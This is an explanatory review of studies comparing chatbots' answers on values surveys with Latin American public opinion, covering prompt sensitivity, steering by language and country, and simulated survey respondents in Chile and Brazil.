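All three chatbots most resembled men and people interested in politics. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard also resembled older and more educated people. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo's resemblance to respondents was significantly linked to their ideology overall, and the model was closer to Argentines on the right. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were closest to liberals in the United States. Both findings can be true because they concern different models and questions, and Argentines on the right don't necessarily share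 the views of American conservatives.

Bard resembled people on the right on questions about the economy or international relations, and people on the left on questions about democracy. An overall profile therefore depends on how many questions a survey devotes to each subject. The subjects are covered separately in later sections.

When a question mentioned "our country", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it did not know which country the question meant, but Bard and Cohere's model took it to mean the United States. Those two responses are direct evidence of an American default, which will give an Argentine the wrong answer about "our" economy, but the default is an assumption about the user and not a value. Fundar compared the chatbots only with Argentines, so its study cannot show whether their other answers were closer to American opinion.

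Refusals are now less common but still vary between developers. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked newer models the bare question, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer 99.7 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 92.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.1 percent. Differences between GPT-5.4 and Gemini may therefore still partly reflect which questions each model answered.

### How much the method changes the result

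Liu and colleagues tested whether small changes to their prompt would alter the scores. They shuffled the answer options, showed three sample questions instead of five, and changed the percentages in the samples. The country scores before and after each change had correlations of 0.966 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. When they replaced the alignment score with two other measures of distance, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.93. A model therefore matches roughly the same countries well or badly across these changes, as long as the researchers keep asking for written percentages.

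Results are much less stable when models choose answers themselves. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 WVS questions to four small open models and varied whether they gave a number immediately or reasoned first. The study also varied whether they always used the most likely next word or, as is more common in practice, drew words at random according to their probabilities.

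Libovický put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, squared the difference between the model's average and the public's on each question, and averaged the results. By this measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and its words were sampled at random, its distance from Americans was 0.022, which is about as close as Western publics are to one another. When the most likely words were used instead, the distance rose to 0.188, more than twice that between Germany and Iran.

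People's answers to different questions tend to go together in certain ways, and the setting with the closest average match reproduced these relationships poorly, which can't be seen from averages. Libovický measured how far apart two groups are in these relationships. The distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of human populations, but 1.62 between the Mistral model and Americans, because the model's answers followed a much more rigid pattern than people's do.

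A model that always linked democracy with the separation of powers would make the same kind of error in most of Latin America, even if it matched the public on each separate question. An ordinary alignment score would not show this error.

The tone of the prompt also matters. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions with neutral, friendly and combative instructions, then placed the models on a map of 88 countries whose axes are the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Changing the tone moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between actual countries, but moved a small Qwen model by only 0.1. Two models refused too many questions to be placed.

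To judge how far they could trust each answer, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for every model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers to a question vary more than the answers of different models do. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 valid pairs of model and question (42 percent), including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o. A high ratio makes it hard to tell models apart, but all the models could still differ from a given country in the same direction. Every model that the researchers could place on the map was in the half where self-expression values are stronger, which they read as a Western leaning.

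The closest match can also depend on the questionnaire and the list of countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries, none of them in Latin America. Five models, including GPT-5, came closest to the United States. But GPT-4 matched every country well except the United States, and matched Iran best, whereas in the study by Liu and colleagues it scored high with the United States. A study that leaves out Chile or Uruguay also cannot show whether a model that seems American would be closer to one of them.

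Libovický found that a stable average requires asking a model each question about 100 times, whereas most earlier studies asked between one and ten times. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) asked some of the newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each question 20 times, but compared their answers only with those of Europeans.

Differences of a few thousandths between countries therefore mean very little. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.002 higher with the United States than with Chile, but asking the questions in Spanish raised its Chilean score by 0.010. Larger differences that recur across models are more reliable. All eight models scored 0.022 to 0.033 higher with Chile than with Brazil, although they are not eight independent tests because the models learned from similar text.

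The case that models lean towards the United States is stronger because studies with different questionnaires and measures support it. But Liu and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues both collected far fewer than 100 answers to each question. Their scores don't show how often a current chatbot would give each answer over many conversations with users in Santiago or Lima.

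## Where models stand on authority, redistribution, religion and trust

A score for a whole questionnaire measures how far a model's answers are from a public's, but not in which direction. Finding the direction requires the answers to individual questions, which few studies publish. In the available results, some models accept homosexuality more fully than any country's public does, and models tend to favour public provision in general terms. The results show no common direction on respect for authority or the importance of God, and include very little on trust in institutions.

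### How the Inglehart–Welzel map works

Much of the evidence comes from a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised to compare countries. A country's position depends on its people's answers to ten survey questions. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values.

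| Axis | Questions that mainly determine it |
|---|---|
| Survival to self-expression | Trust in other people; happiness; signing petitions; whether homosexuality is justifiable; whether free speech and a say in government matter more than order and stable prices |
| Traditional to secular-rational | Respect for authority; importance of God; whether abortion is justifiable; national pride; which qualities children should learn |

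None of the ten questions concerns redistribution or trust in institutions.

To place a population, researchers first put the ten answers on a common scale by subtracting each question's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds two weighted sums of the answers that capture as much variation as possible. The researchers rotate these so that each draws mainly on its own group of questions, and rescale them:

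horizontal position = 1.81 × first sum + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × second sum − 0.01

Both sums average zero, so an average population sits at about 0.38 across and −0.01 up. The two coordinates account for only 39 percent of the variation in people's answers, so two populations at the same point can still disagree on many questions. On published versions of the map, most Latin American countries are in the traditional half, and the United States is more traditional than northern Europe.

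### GPT models and northern Europe

The best-known study to place language models on the map is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They put the ten questions in English to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and compared the results with 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and, for every model except GPT-3, averaged the results over ten versions of that phrase.

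GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4 to Australia. The article's text gives a distance for only one Latin American country, Uruguay, which was about 1.57 units from GPT-4o. The average over all countries was 2.42. Uruguay is the region's least religious country, so most other Latin American countries are probably further from GPT-4o.

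The models therefore differed from Latin Americans, but their values were not distinctively American. Tao and colleagues list the three nearest countries for four of the models, and the United States is not on any of the four lists. On the map, these models were closer to northern European countries and Australia than to the United States, where they were built.

All five models leaned towards self-expression. On the traditional-secular axis, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional, and the other two were near the world average.

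Comparing models with countries makes the models look more unusual than they are. A country's point on the map averages the answers of thousands of people who disagree, while a model's point comes from repeated, nearly identical answers. A liberal Peruvian could have the same position as GPT-4o without being unusual in Peru. But the models were asked to answer as an average human, and accurate answers would have put them near the centre of the map.

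### Newer models on the same map

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise in 2026 and found that all ten models they could place also leaned toward self-expression. The table shows six of them.

| | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 88 countries | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
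| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, was about one unit from the average country, and GPT-4o was more than three units away. On the vertical axis, which includes the questions about authority and God, six of the ten models were more secular than the average country and four were more traditional. The map's most consistent finding, the models' lean towards self-expression, is on the other axis, so it doesn't show that models are more secular or less deferential than Latin Americans.

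Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told five open models to answer as people in 234 occupations, without naming a country. They matched each occupational field to the nearest of eight cultural regions, including Latin America. Most fields stayed on the self-expression side, close to Protestant Europe. Religion and theology moved towards traditional values but was still closest to the English-speaking countries.

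A second kind of test uses situations instead of survey questions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 224 short scenarios, each with a choice between two reasonable courses of action. Half of the scenarios set obedience against autonomy, choice, equality or voice, and the other half set sacred values against secular ones. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side.

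The ranking of the models stayed much the same across topics, between English and Russian, and whether the model was giving advice or judging someone else's behaviour, but the scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale. The benchmark can therefore show that one model is more secular than another, but not that either is more secular than Peru, especially as no people have answered the scenarios. The order of the options may also have affected the scores, because a model that simply favoured second options would appear to hold strong values. Didenko and colleagues could identify which option counts towards the score in 141 scenarios. It was the second option in 129 of them, and the main test never swapped the order.

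### Authority

The map's question about greater respect for authority was one of the two most reliable in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, so the models' answers depended relatively little on chance and wording. But the models disagreed with one another. Their average answers had a standard deviation of 0.59 on a three-point scale, so some models must have been more than a full step apart. Without each model's answer, nobody can tell which were more deferential than Latin Americans.

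Questions about strong leaders are closer to the region's political disputes. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 models 89 political statements, including the WVS item on a leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. GPT-4 was the most capable model tested. Each statement appeared in its original wording, reworded, and with its political direction reversed. The reversed version of the strong-leader item calls for a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters.

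For the statements on each side, the researchers subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed, and then combined the two sides:

political leaning = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

Scores range from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agreed with both versions of the strong-leader statement would score zero on that statement, and Faulborn and colleagues would call it unbiased. That label is reasonable if the two views exclude each other. But in much of Latin America, people who approve of a president unobstructed by courts and opposition are also more likely to say they support democracy. A model that reproduced this combination of views would score as neutral.

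Some evidence suggests that models' leftward leaning does not extend to questions of order. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared 66 models with 184 members of the Swiss parliament on Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find like-minded candidates. The models stood significantly to the left in nine of 13 policy areas, but not on security or on democracy and the media. Barmettler also cites a 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues, in which models leaned left on welfare and the environment and right on law and order. A model can therefore give progressive answers on most subjects and still express some support for the firm policing that many Latin Americans want.

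The evidence shows a clear direction only on democracy itself, and it comes from an old model. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested in 2023 put a good democracy ahead of a strong economy far more consistently than Americans did. It would probably differ from Latin Americans too, since about half of them would accept an undemocratic government that solved their problems. But because the model was also far from Americans, its gap with Latin Americans is poor evidence of an imported value.

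### Redistribution

None of the models Faulborn and colleagues tested was clearly on the right on either economic or cultural questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned noticeably left and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The models furthest to the left were only about halfway between the centre and the left end of the scale.

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, exaggerated GPT-3.5 Turbo's leaning to the left compared with the WVS statements. According to the researchers, most earlier work on this subject relied on poorly documented questionnaires like this one, whose makers have published little about how they developed it.

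On state assistance, though, one quiz item had the opposite effect. GPT-3.5 agreed with its statement that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with the WVS statement that the government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues attribute these opposite responses to the framing.

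The two answers are coded as opposites, but they don't contradict each other. A person can want the state to provide for everyone who needs help and make an exception for those who turn down work. Still, the two answers show that a single item can't establish a model's view of the welfare state.

GPT-3.5 may also have agreed simply because both items invited agreement. Didenko and colleagues describe research by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite, so their answers to oppositely worded statements were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82). The models' answers were positively correlated (0.61 to 0.81) because they tended to agree with both.

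World Values Survey respondents weigh government responsibility against individual responsibility on a single scale, but Faulborn and colleagues turned one end of that scale into a statement to accept or reject. A model's agreement with that statement is therefore not comparable with the survey's results for Peru or Mexico. The statement is more like the AmericasBarometer's item on reducing inequality, with which 65 percent of Peruvians agree. On that type of question, an egalitarian model would side with the majority.

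Models may also be less egalitarian about particular policies than about principles. Barmettler gave eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and asked for a yes or no vote on each. On the Smartvote questionnaire, these models had agreed with the Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the referenda, they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referenda.

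Caution seems to explain two cases. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other models had no significant tendency toward yes or no.

Barmettler concludes that models give progressive answers on principles but more centrist ones when questions involve real trade-offs. The tests don't separate principles from trade-offs so cleanly, because many Smartvote questions are quite specific, such as one proposing a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote questions also came with arguments for and against, which the referendum summaries in the main test did not. The answer scale changed from four options to two, and the analysis left out eight questions on dividing up the budget, where left and right often differ most. The shift to the centre is still worth testing in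 Latin America, where a chatbot might favour narrowing the gap between rich and poor but advise against a particular pension or tax reform.

Neither study measures whether models are more egalitarian than Latin Americans or than people in the United States. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models' answers share a view of people as equal and interdependent, but it has no human answers to the same questionnaire for comparison. Even with such answers, the United States would not differ sharply from every Latin American country. On a 1-to-5 scale of individualism that *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) derives from the WVS, Brazil scores 2.98, Mexico 3.32 and the United States 3.52, so a model that was much too individualist for Mexicans would also be too individualist for Americans.

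### Religion

The clearest result on any single question concerns sexual morality. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B chose 10 every time they gave a usable answer, according to Nguyen and Ahmad. No country's public unanimously chooses 10, so these models were more permissive than the public in Latin America, the United States or anywhere else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent. Its answer to the first version of the prompt differed from its answers to 25 of the other 29 versions, though usually only slightly.

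The models differed widely from one another on the importance of God, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. Some also gave inconsistent answers when the prompt was reworded. Mistral 7B answered only 18 of the 30 versions of the prompt, and its answers ranged over much of the scale.

Small changes in a question's wording also affected its reliability. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model refused the original wording, and this was the least reliable of their ten questions. When they restored the survey's own "How important is God in your life?", the question rose to sixth in reliability, and the one about abortion became the least reliable.

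Refusals hide some of the gap between models and the public. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer any of the 30 versions of the question about abortion, or any of the 30 about homosexuality. A devout public and a permissive model would probably differ most on these questions, so a study that drops unanswered questions can make the two look more alike than they are.

Whether models mention religion unprompted may be more informative than how they answer the question about God. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) finds that models other than Grok 4.20 seldom bring religion into everyday ethical advice, except on subjects such as grief. About two-thirds of Latin Americans call religion very important in their lives, so this advice is more secular than many of them would expect. Many people in the United States are religious too, so part of this gap also exists there.

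### Trust

On the map's question about trust, few Latin Americans say that most people can be trusted, so a model that always said so would be far more trusting than they are. Nguyen and Ahmad report a standard deviation between models of 0.44, which implies that some models chose trust and others chose caution, since the maximum for a question with two options is about 0.5, when models split evenly. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also appear to have switched sides on about a fifth to a quarter of the 30 prompts.

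Tao and colleagues warn that people who write with GPT may convey more trust in others than they intend. They infer this from the models' position on the self-expression axis, which combines a question about trust with four others. Acceptance of homosexuality alone could move a model far along that axis, so its position is weak evidence about trust.

No published study appears to compare models' default answers on trust in institutions with Latin American survey results. Studies that use the whole WVS give one score for all subjects. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) covers seven questions on trust in bodies such as parliament, the police and political parties, but its models answered as simulated Europeans.

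*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reports a few individual answers. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The model chose "quite a lot" when asked about confidence in the World Health Organization, and "not at all" when asked how often the police or military interfere with people's private lives in the neighbourhood. The model has no neighbourhood, but its answer describes one with restrained security forces, which many Latin Americans would not recognise as their own.

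No comparison exists partly because the question is hard to put to a model. A question about confidence in "parliament" has no definite meaning for a model until the prompt names a country, and naming one is a form of steering. Questions about international organisations avoid this problem, but a model's confidence in the World Health Organization tells us little about how it would describe Peru's Congress, which 7 percent of Peruvians trust.

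## Models told to answer as a Latin American country or person

When a prompt names a country, the reply depends on what the model has learned about that country and how well the prompt elicits that knowledge, so it is no longer a default answer. Researchers steer models this way partly to measure their local knowledge, and partly because some researchers, like some companies, would like to use steered models in place of polls.

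### Language, country and examples

Telling a model to answer as an Argentine specifies a country, while asking a question in Spanish only gives a clue about who is asking. Adding a personal profile, with traits such as age, schooling and religion, turns the model into a simulated respondent. A prompt can also include real survey results from the same population on other questions, so the model can infer what that population is like, but this requires an existing survey.

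In their 2025 study, Liu and colleagues tried steering models by language, country and examples. They tested ten countries, choosing ones where the WVS had used a single language. As in their unsteered test, the models gave a percentage for each option. The table gives the alignment scores for the four Latin American countries, averaged over eight models.

| Prompt | Argentina | Brazil | Chile | Uruguay |
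|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.863 |
| Local language, no country | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| English, country named | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Local language, country named | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| English, country named, five real examples | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.874 |
| Local language, country named, five real examples | 0.883 | 0.886 | 0.900 | 0.876 |

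Steering helped slightly in all four countries. The best combination for each country cut the models' original distance from Brazilians by 22 percent, from Argentines by 19 percent, from Chileans by 16 percent and from Uruguayans by 9 percent.

Spanish on its own produced an average gain of only under 0.01 for Argentina and Chile and close to zero for Uruguay, and none of the three gains was statistically significant. Portuguese added 0.016 for Brazil, and Chinese added 0.024 for China.

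Liu and colleagues suggest that Spanish may pull a model towards the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries rather than that of any one country. This is plausible because people in some twenty countries write in Spanish, so a question in Spanish is weak evidence of whether the user is Uruguayan or Mexican, whereas most Portuguese speakers are Brazilian. A country far from the Spanish-speaking average would then gain least from prompts in Spanish, which fits Uruguay, the least religious country in the region.

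But no large group of countries shares Korean, and it still raised South Korea's score by only 0.008, about as much as Spanish raised Argentina's. Something else must limit the effect of Korean, and it may limit the effect of Spanish too. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the Spanish answers moved closer to a Spanish-speaking average.

Results also varied widely between models. Across the three Spanish-speaking countries and eight models, Spanish alone raised the score in 14 of 24 cases. DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.028 for Chile and 0.029 for Argentina, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost at least 0.010 for all three countries. Language barely affected GPT-5, the newest model in the study. Its score rose by 0.001 for Argentina and fell slightly for Chile, Uruguay and Brazil. Naming the country had a larger effect, adding 0.016 for Argentina and 0.015 for Brazil.

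Other studies also find that language is a weak cue. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but this did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. They measured the probabilities behind the model's own choices, so the 2025 results may be better because language improves a model's description of a population more than it changes its own choices. Consistent with this, Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming the user's country helped GPT-5.4 much less than asking it to predict a local's answer.

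### What a country's name adds

A European study isolates the effect of the country's name better than any Latin American one. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, two small open models answered 42 survey questions as people from 30 countries. When the profile contained only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages were almost uncorrelated with the real ones (the median correlation per question was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. Adding further details, such as education, income and political orientation, did not consistently improve it.

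The models therefore seem to apply one set of expectations to each country and give much the same answers whoever the person is. Those expectations may come from what outsiders say about the country. People tend to agree about a country's national character even when they are wrong about its population's average traits, and a model trained on what they say would repeat the error. The same paper cites research by Kamruzzaman and Kim, which found that models assigned a nationality rated Western European nations more favourably than Latin American ones.

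The average of neighbouring countries' real survey answers was closer to each country's level than any version of the simulation. A researcher without a survey of Paraguay might also get closer estimates from its neighbours' recent surveys than from a model told to be Paraguayan. However, nobody appears to have tested this in the region, and larger models may do better than the two in the study.

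The models also ranked countries in reverse order on some questions when the prompt gave only a range of numbers for the answer. Labeling the ends of the scale in words corrected this. A steered model can therefore score poorly from misreading the scale as well as from lacking information about the country.

### Simulated Chileans

González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, gave models the profiles of 1,482 real Chileans and compared each simulated answer with that person's actual answer. The Centro de Estudios Públicos (CEP), a Chilean research centre, had interviewed these people face to face in August and September 2024. One version of each profile listed region, urban or rural area, age, sex, education, socioeconomic group and occupation. The other added the person's interest in politics and ideological identification.

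The researchers first tested 13 models on one question, which asks people to rate the country's economic situation on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. The models correctly predicted the answers of 44 to 55 percent of people. Adding the political information raised accuracy for five models and lowered it for seven.

Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5) then answered 16 questions on the economy, politics, democracy and trust in institutions. Each model answered every question using two kinds of profile for each of the 1,482 people, which produced 189,696 synthetic profiles.

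The models did best on questions about trust. Three of them matched 94.0 percent of people on confidence in political parties, and both GPT models matched 89.3 percent on confidence in Congress. González-Bustamante and colleagues call this excellent performance and report accuracy above 90 percent on trust items, but among the 15 best pairings of model and question, only those on political parties passed 90 percent. The best results for the courts, television and the government were about 81 to 82 percent.

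High accuracy is easy to reach when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose that a share p of people choose the most common answer and that a model gives this answer for every profile. The study's three measures then take fixed values:

accuracy = p

precision = p²

F1 score = 2p² / (1 + p)

Precision for an answer is the share of the model's predictions of that answer that are correct. The overall score is an average across answers, weighted by how many people gave each one. The model never predicts the less common answers, so they count as zero in the average. The F1 score combines precision with recall, which is the share of people who gave an answer for whom the model predicted it.

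With p at 0.940, the formulas give a precision of 0.884 and an F1 score of 0.911. The study reports 0.883 and 0.911 for all three models on political parties. With p at 0.893, they give 0.797 and 0.842, which are exactly the figures for both GPT models on Congress. These models almost certainly gave every simulated Chilean the same answer. (A majority of 94 percent also suggests that the researchers merged "low confidence" and "no confidence".)

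Always answering that a Chilean does not trust political parties would have scored just as well, without any profiles. On Congress, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 did vary their answers from person to person, and as a result they matched only 82.2 and 77.7 percent of people, fewer than before. The models reproduced Chileans' general distrust of these institutions but could not identify the few Chileans who trust them.

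Results were far worse on a question about democracy and authoritarian rule, whose three statements are nearly the same as Latinobarómetro's. GPT-4o mini's F1 score was 18 points lower on this question than on the one about the country's economic situation, which puts it at roughly 0.3. Chileans disagree more about this than about political parties, so predicting the same answer for everyone cannot score well.

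The researchers also compared how well GPT-4o mini matched the answers of different groups. It matched people aged 45 to 59 best, with an F1 score 3.4 points higher than for those under 30. They found no significant difference between men and women or between urban and rural respondents, and they did not test education or social class. The model may be better at matching middle-aged people, but its score could also be higher because more people in that group gave the majority answer.

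### Chile and the United States

*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025) compared how well GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Mistral model represent Chileans and Americans. The gaps in Chile affected women, older people, religious people and those with less education. Mardones's *Sesgo en la IA* (2026) and El Mostrador's *Sesgos en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) covered the comparison in July 2026, when all four models were already old.

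The models predicted individual people's votes in the 2020 American presidential election and the 2021 Chilean presidential run-off, as well as their views on abortion. For Chile, they also predicted votes in the 2022 referendum on a new constitution. The Chilean profiles again came from CEP surveys. The table shows the results for the two presidential elections. Accuracy is the share of people whose vote the model predicted correctly, and similarity measures how closely the simulated vote shares match the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

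| Model | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, Chile | Similarity, US | Similarity, Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

All four models were much worse at predicting individual Chileans. But the two GPT models reproduced Chile's vote shares about as well as those of the United States, so anyone who looked only at the totals would have missed the problem.

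Abeliuk and colleagues attribute the gap to training data centred on the United States. To check whether Chileans are simply harder to predict, they trained a random forest, a conventional statistical model, on the survey answers it then had to predict. It reached 0.92 for American votes and 0.90 for Chilean ones, which suggests that the profiles contain the information needed to predict votes in both countries.

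This check is weaker than it looks, because a random forest can partly memorise the people in its training data. On abortion it reached 0.97 in Chile but only 0.70 in the United States, a gap that is hard to explain by predictability alone. Dividing GPT-4 Turbo's scores on abortion by these figures makes it look far worse in Chile than in the United States (0.54 against 0.87), while the raw gap was much smaller (0.52 against 0.61).

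Party and ideology account for much of the American advantage. Without political information in the profiles, the Llama model's accuracy fell to 0.61 for American votes and 0.54 for Chilean ones, narrowing the gap from 19 points to seven. Party loyalty strongly predicts how Americans vote, while Chilean parties have lost many of their loyal supporters. A model could therefore do better with American profiles even if its training data covered both countries well. The study does not settle how much of the gap comes from the training data and how much from political differences between the countries.

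Within Chile, with other traits held constant, the Llama model's odds of a correct prediction were an estimated 40 percent lower for people with little education than for the highly educated, 32 percent lower for older adults than for young ones, and 21 percent lower for women and for religious people. The odds were about three times as high for people who placed themselves on the left or the right as for those with no political identity.

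The model did worse for women and for religious people mostly because it did worse for religious women. When the analysis allowed the two traits to interact, the model did not do significantly worse for non-religious women or for religious men. If the same is true in the rest of this largely religious region, simulated respondents misrepresent a large part of the population.

The two Chilean studies disagree about sex and age. González-Bustamante and colleagues found no gap between men and women and no advantage for the young. They used different models and questions from the other study, and at least half of their 16 questions were about trust in institutions, where the same answer often fits both men and women.

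In tests by Abeliuk and colleagues, the language of the prompt made no reliable difference to predictions about individuals. Spanish prompts improved some models' predictions and worsened others', and the most dependable prompt was in English.

### Brazilian voters' choices between policies

Simulated respondents can also choose between policies. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) describes an experiment first published in 2024 with Grandi and Hidalgo. The experiment tests whether software could one day express citizens' preferences on many separate policies, so they don't have to accept one candidate's whole programme. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals.

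The researchers trained six models on the profiles and choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the choices of the other half. LLaMA-2 did best, with 76.7 percent correct, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 70.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models usually beat a simple rule that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They were also right in 65 to 77 percent of the cases where both proposals came from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

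The results depend on training with Brazilian data. Without it, the models always picked whichever proposal came first. With a summary of the favourite candidate's programme in place of training, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the group's preferences less well. A profile in the prompt was therefore not enough for these models, although current ones are much more capable.

The trained models were most useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5 percent of volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised the figure to about 75 percent. Removing traits from the profiles, or writing the profiles in Portuguese, changed the estimates little.

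That last result may mean that the models had mostly learned which proposals are popular and much less about who likes them. The comparison did not include a rule that always chose the more popular proposal, which would have been a good test of this. Gudiño-Rosero also found that all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for people without a degree. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, so the percentages apply only to this group.

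### Recovering totals without recovering people

The Chilean and Brazilian results fit a pattern, described more precisely in newer research, in which simulated samples vary too little. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) recounts work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated averages could match those of real Americans, but the simulated answers clustered too tightly around the average. Nearly half of the relationships between people's traits and their opinions also differed significantly from those among real respondents.

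Simulated differences between groups can also be too large. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which a simulation of American voters exaggerated the effects of gender, ethnicity, age and education even as its overall totals improved. Both errors follow if a model gives nearly everyone with the same profile the same answer. Older religious women, for example, would nearly all agree and would differ sharply from young secular men. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) similarly warns that a simulated public can show recognisable political divisions and still lack the diversity of the real one.

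One remedy is to describe people by their values instead of their demographic traits. A 60-year-old Catholic woman from Temuco may hold almost any view on authority, but if she has already said that she wants strong leaders and distrusts judges, her next answer is easier to guess. The evidence partly supports this. In the Brazilian experiment, predictions helped more when the model had some of a person's own earlier choices. The Llama model in the Chile–United States comparison predicted 69 percent of Chilean votes with political information and 54 percent without it. But political interest and ideology did not consistently help with the question about Chile's economy, so a value helps only if it is relevant to the question.

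The other remedy is to correct the spread afterwards. The simplest version stretches the simulated answers away from their average:

corrected answer = average + k × (simulated answer − average)

where k is the standard deviation of real people's answers divided by that of the simulated ones. If real answers vary twice as much, k is 2 and every simulated person moves twice as far from the average. This repairs the total spread, but everyone stays in the same order, so the correlation between simulated and real individuals does not improve at all. If the model has exaggerated the distance between groups, stretching exaggerates it further. The correction also requires real data on how much people disagree.

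Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested a more thorough correction, which adjusts the answers to every question until their shares match those of real people. They used 100 questions from the WVS in the United States and had six models fill in the questionnaire as people with stated traits, showing each simulated person up to three of their own earlier answers. They then looked at whole sets of answers and measured how far real people are from the most similar simulated person:

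coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the measure focuses on the people the simulation represents worst. A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would.

| Source of the simulated people | Coverage gap |
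|---|---|
| Six models, uncorrected | 1.20 to 1.28 |
| Six models, answer shares corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 |
| Each answer drawn at random from real shares | 1.16 |
| Statistical model that also links pairs of questions | 1.04 |

Without the correction, the models did worse than a procedure that draws each answer independently, so that a simulated person's opinions are unrelated to one another. The correction made them slightly better than that procedure, but still worse than the statistical model. The two non-AI methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people the methods were meant to reproduce. Larger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap in some tests, but no version beat the statistical model.

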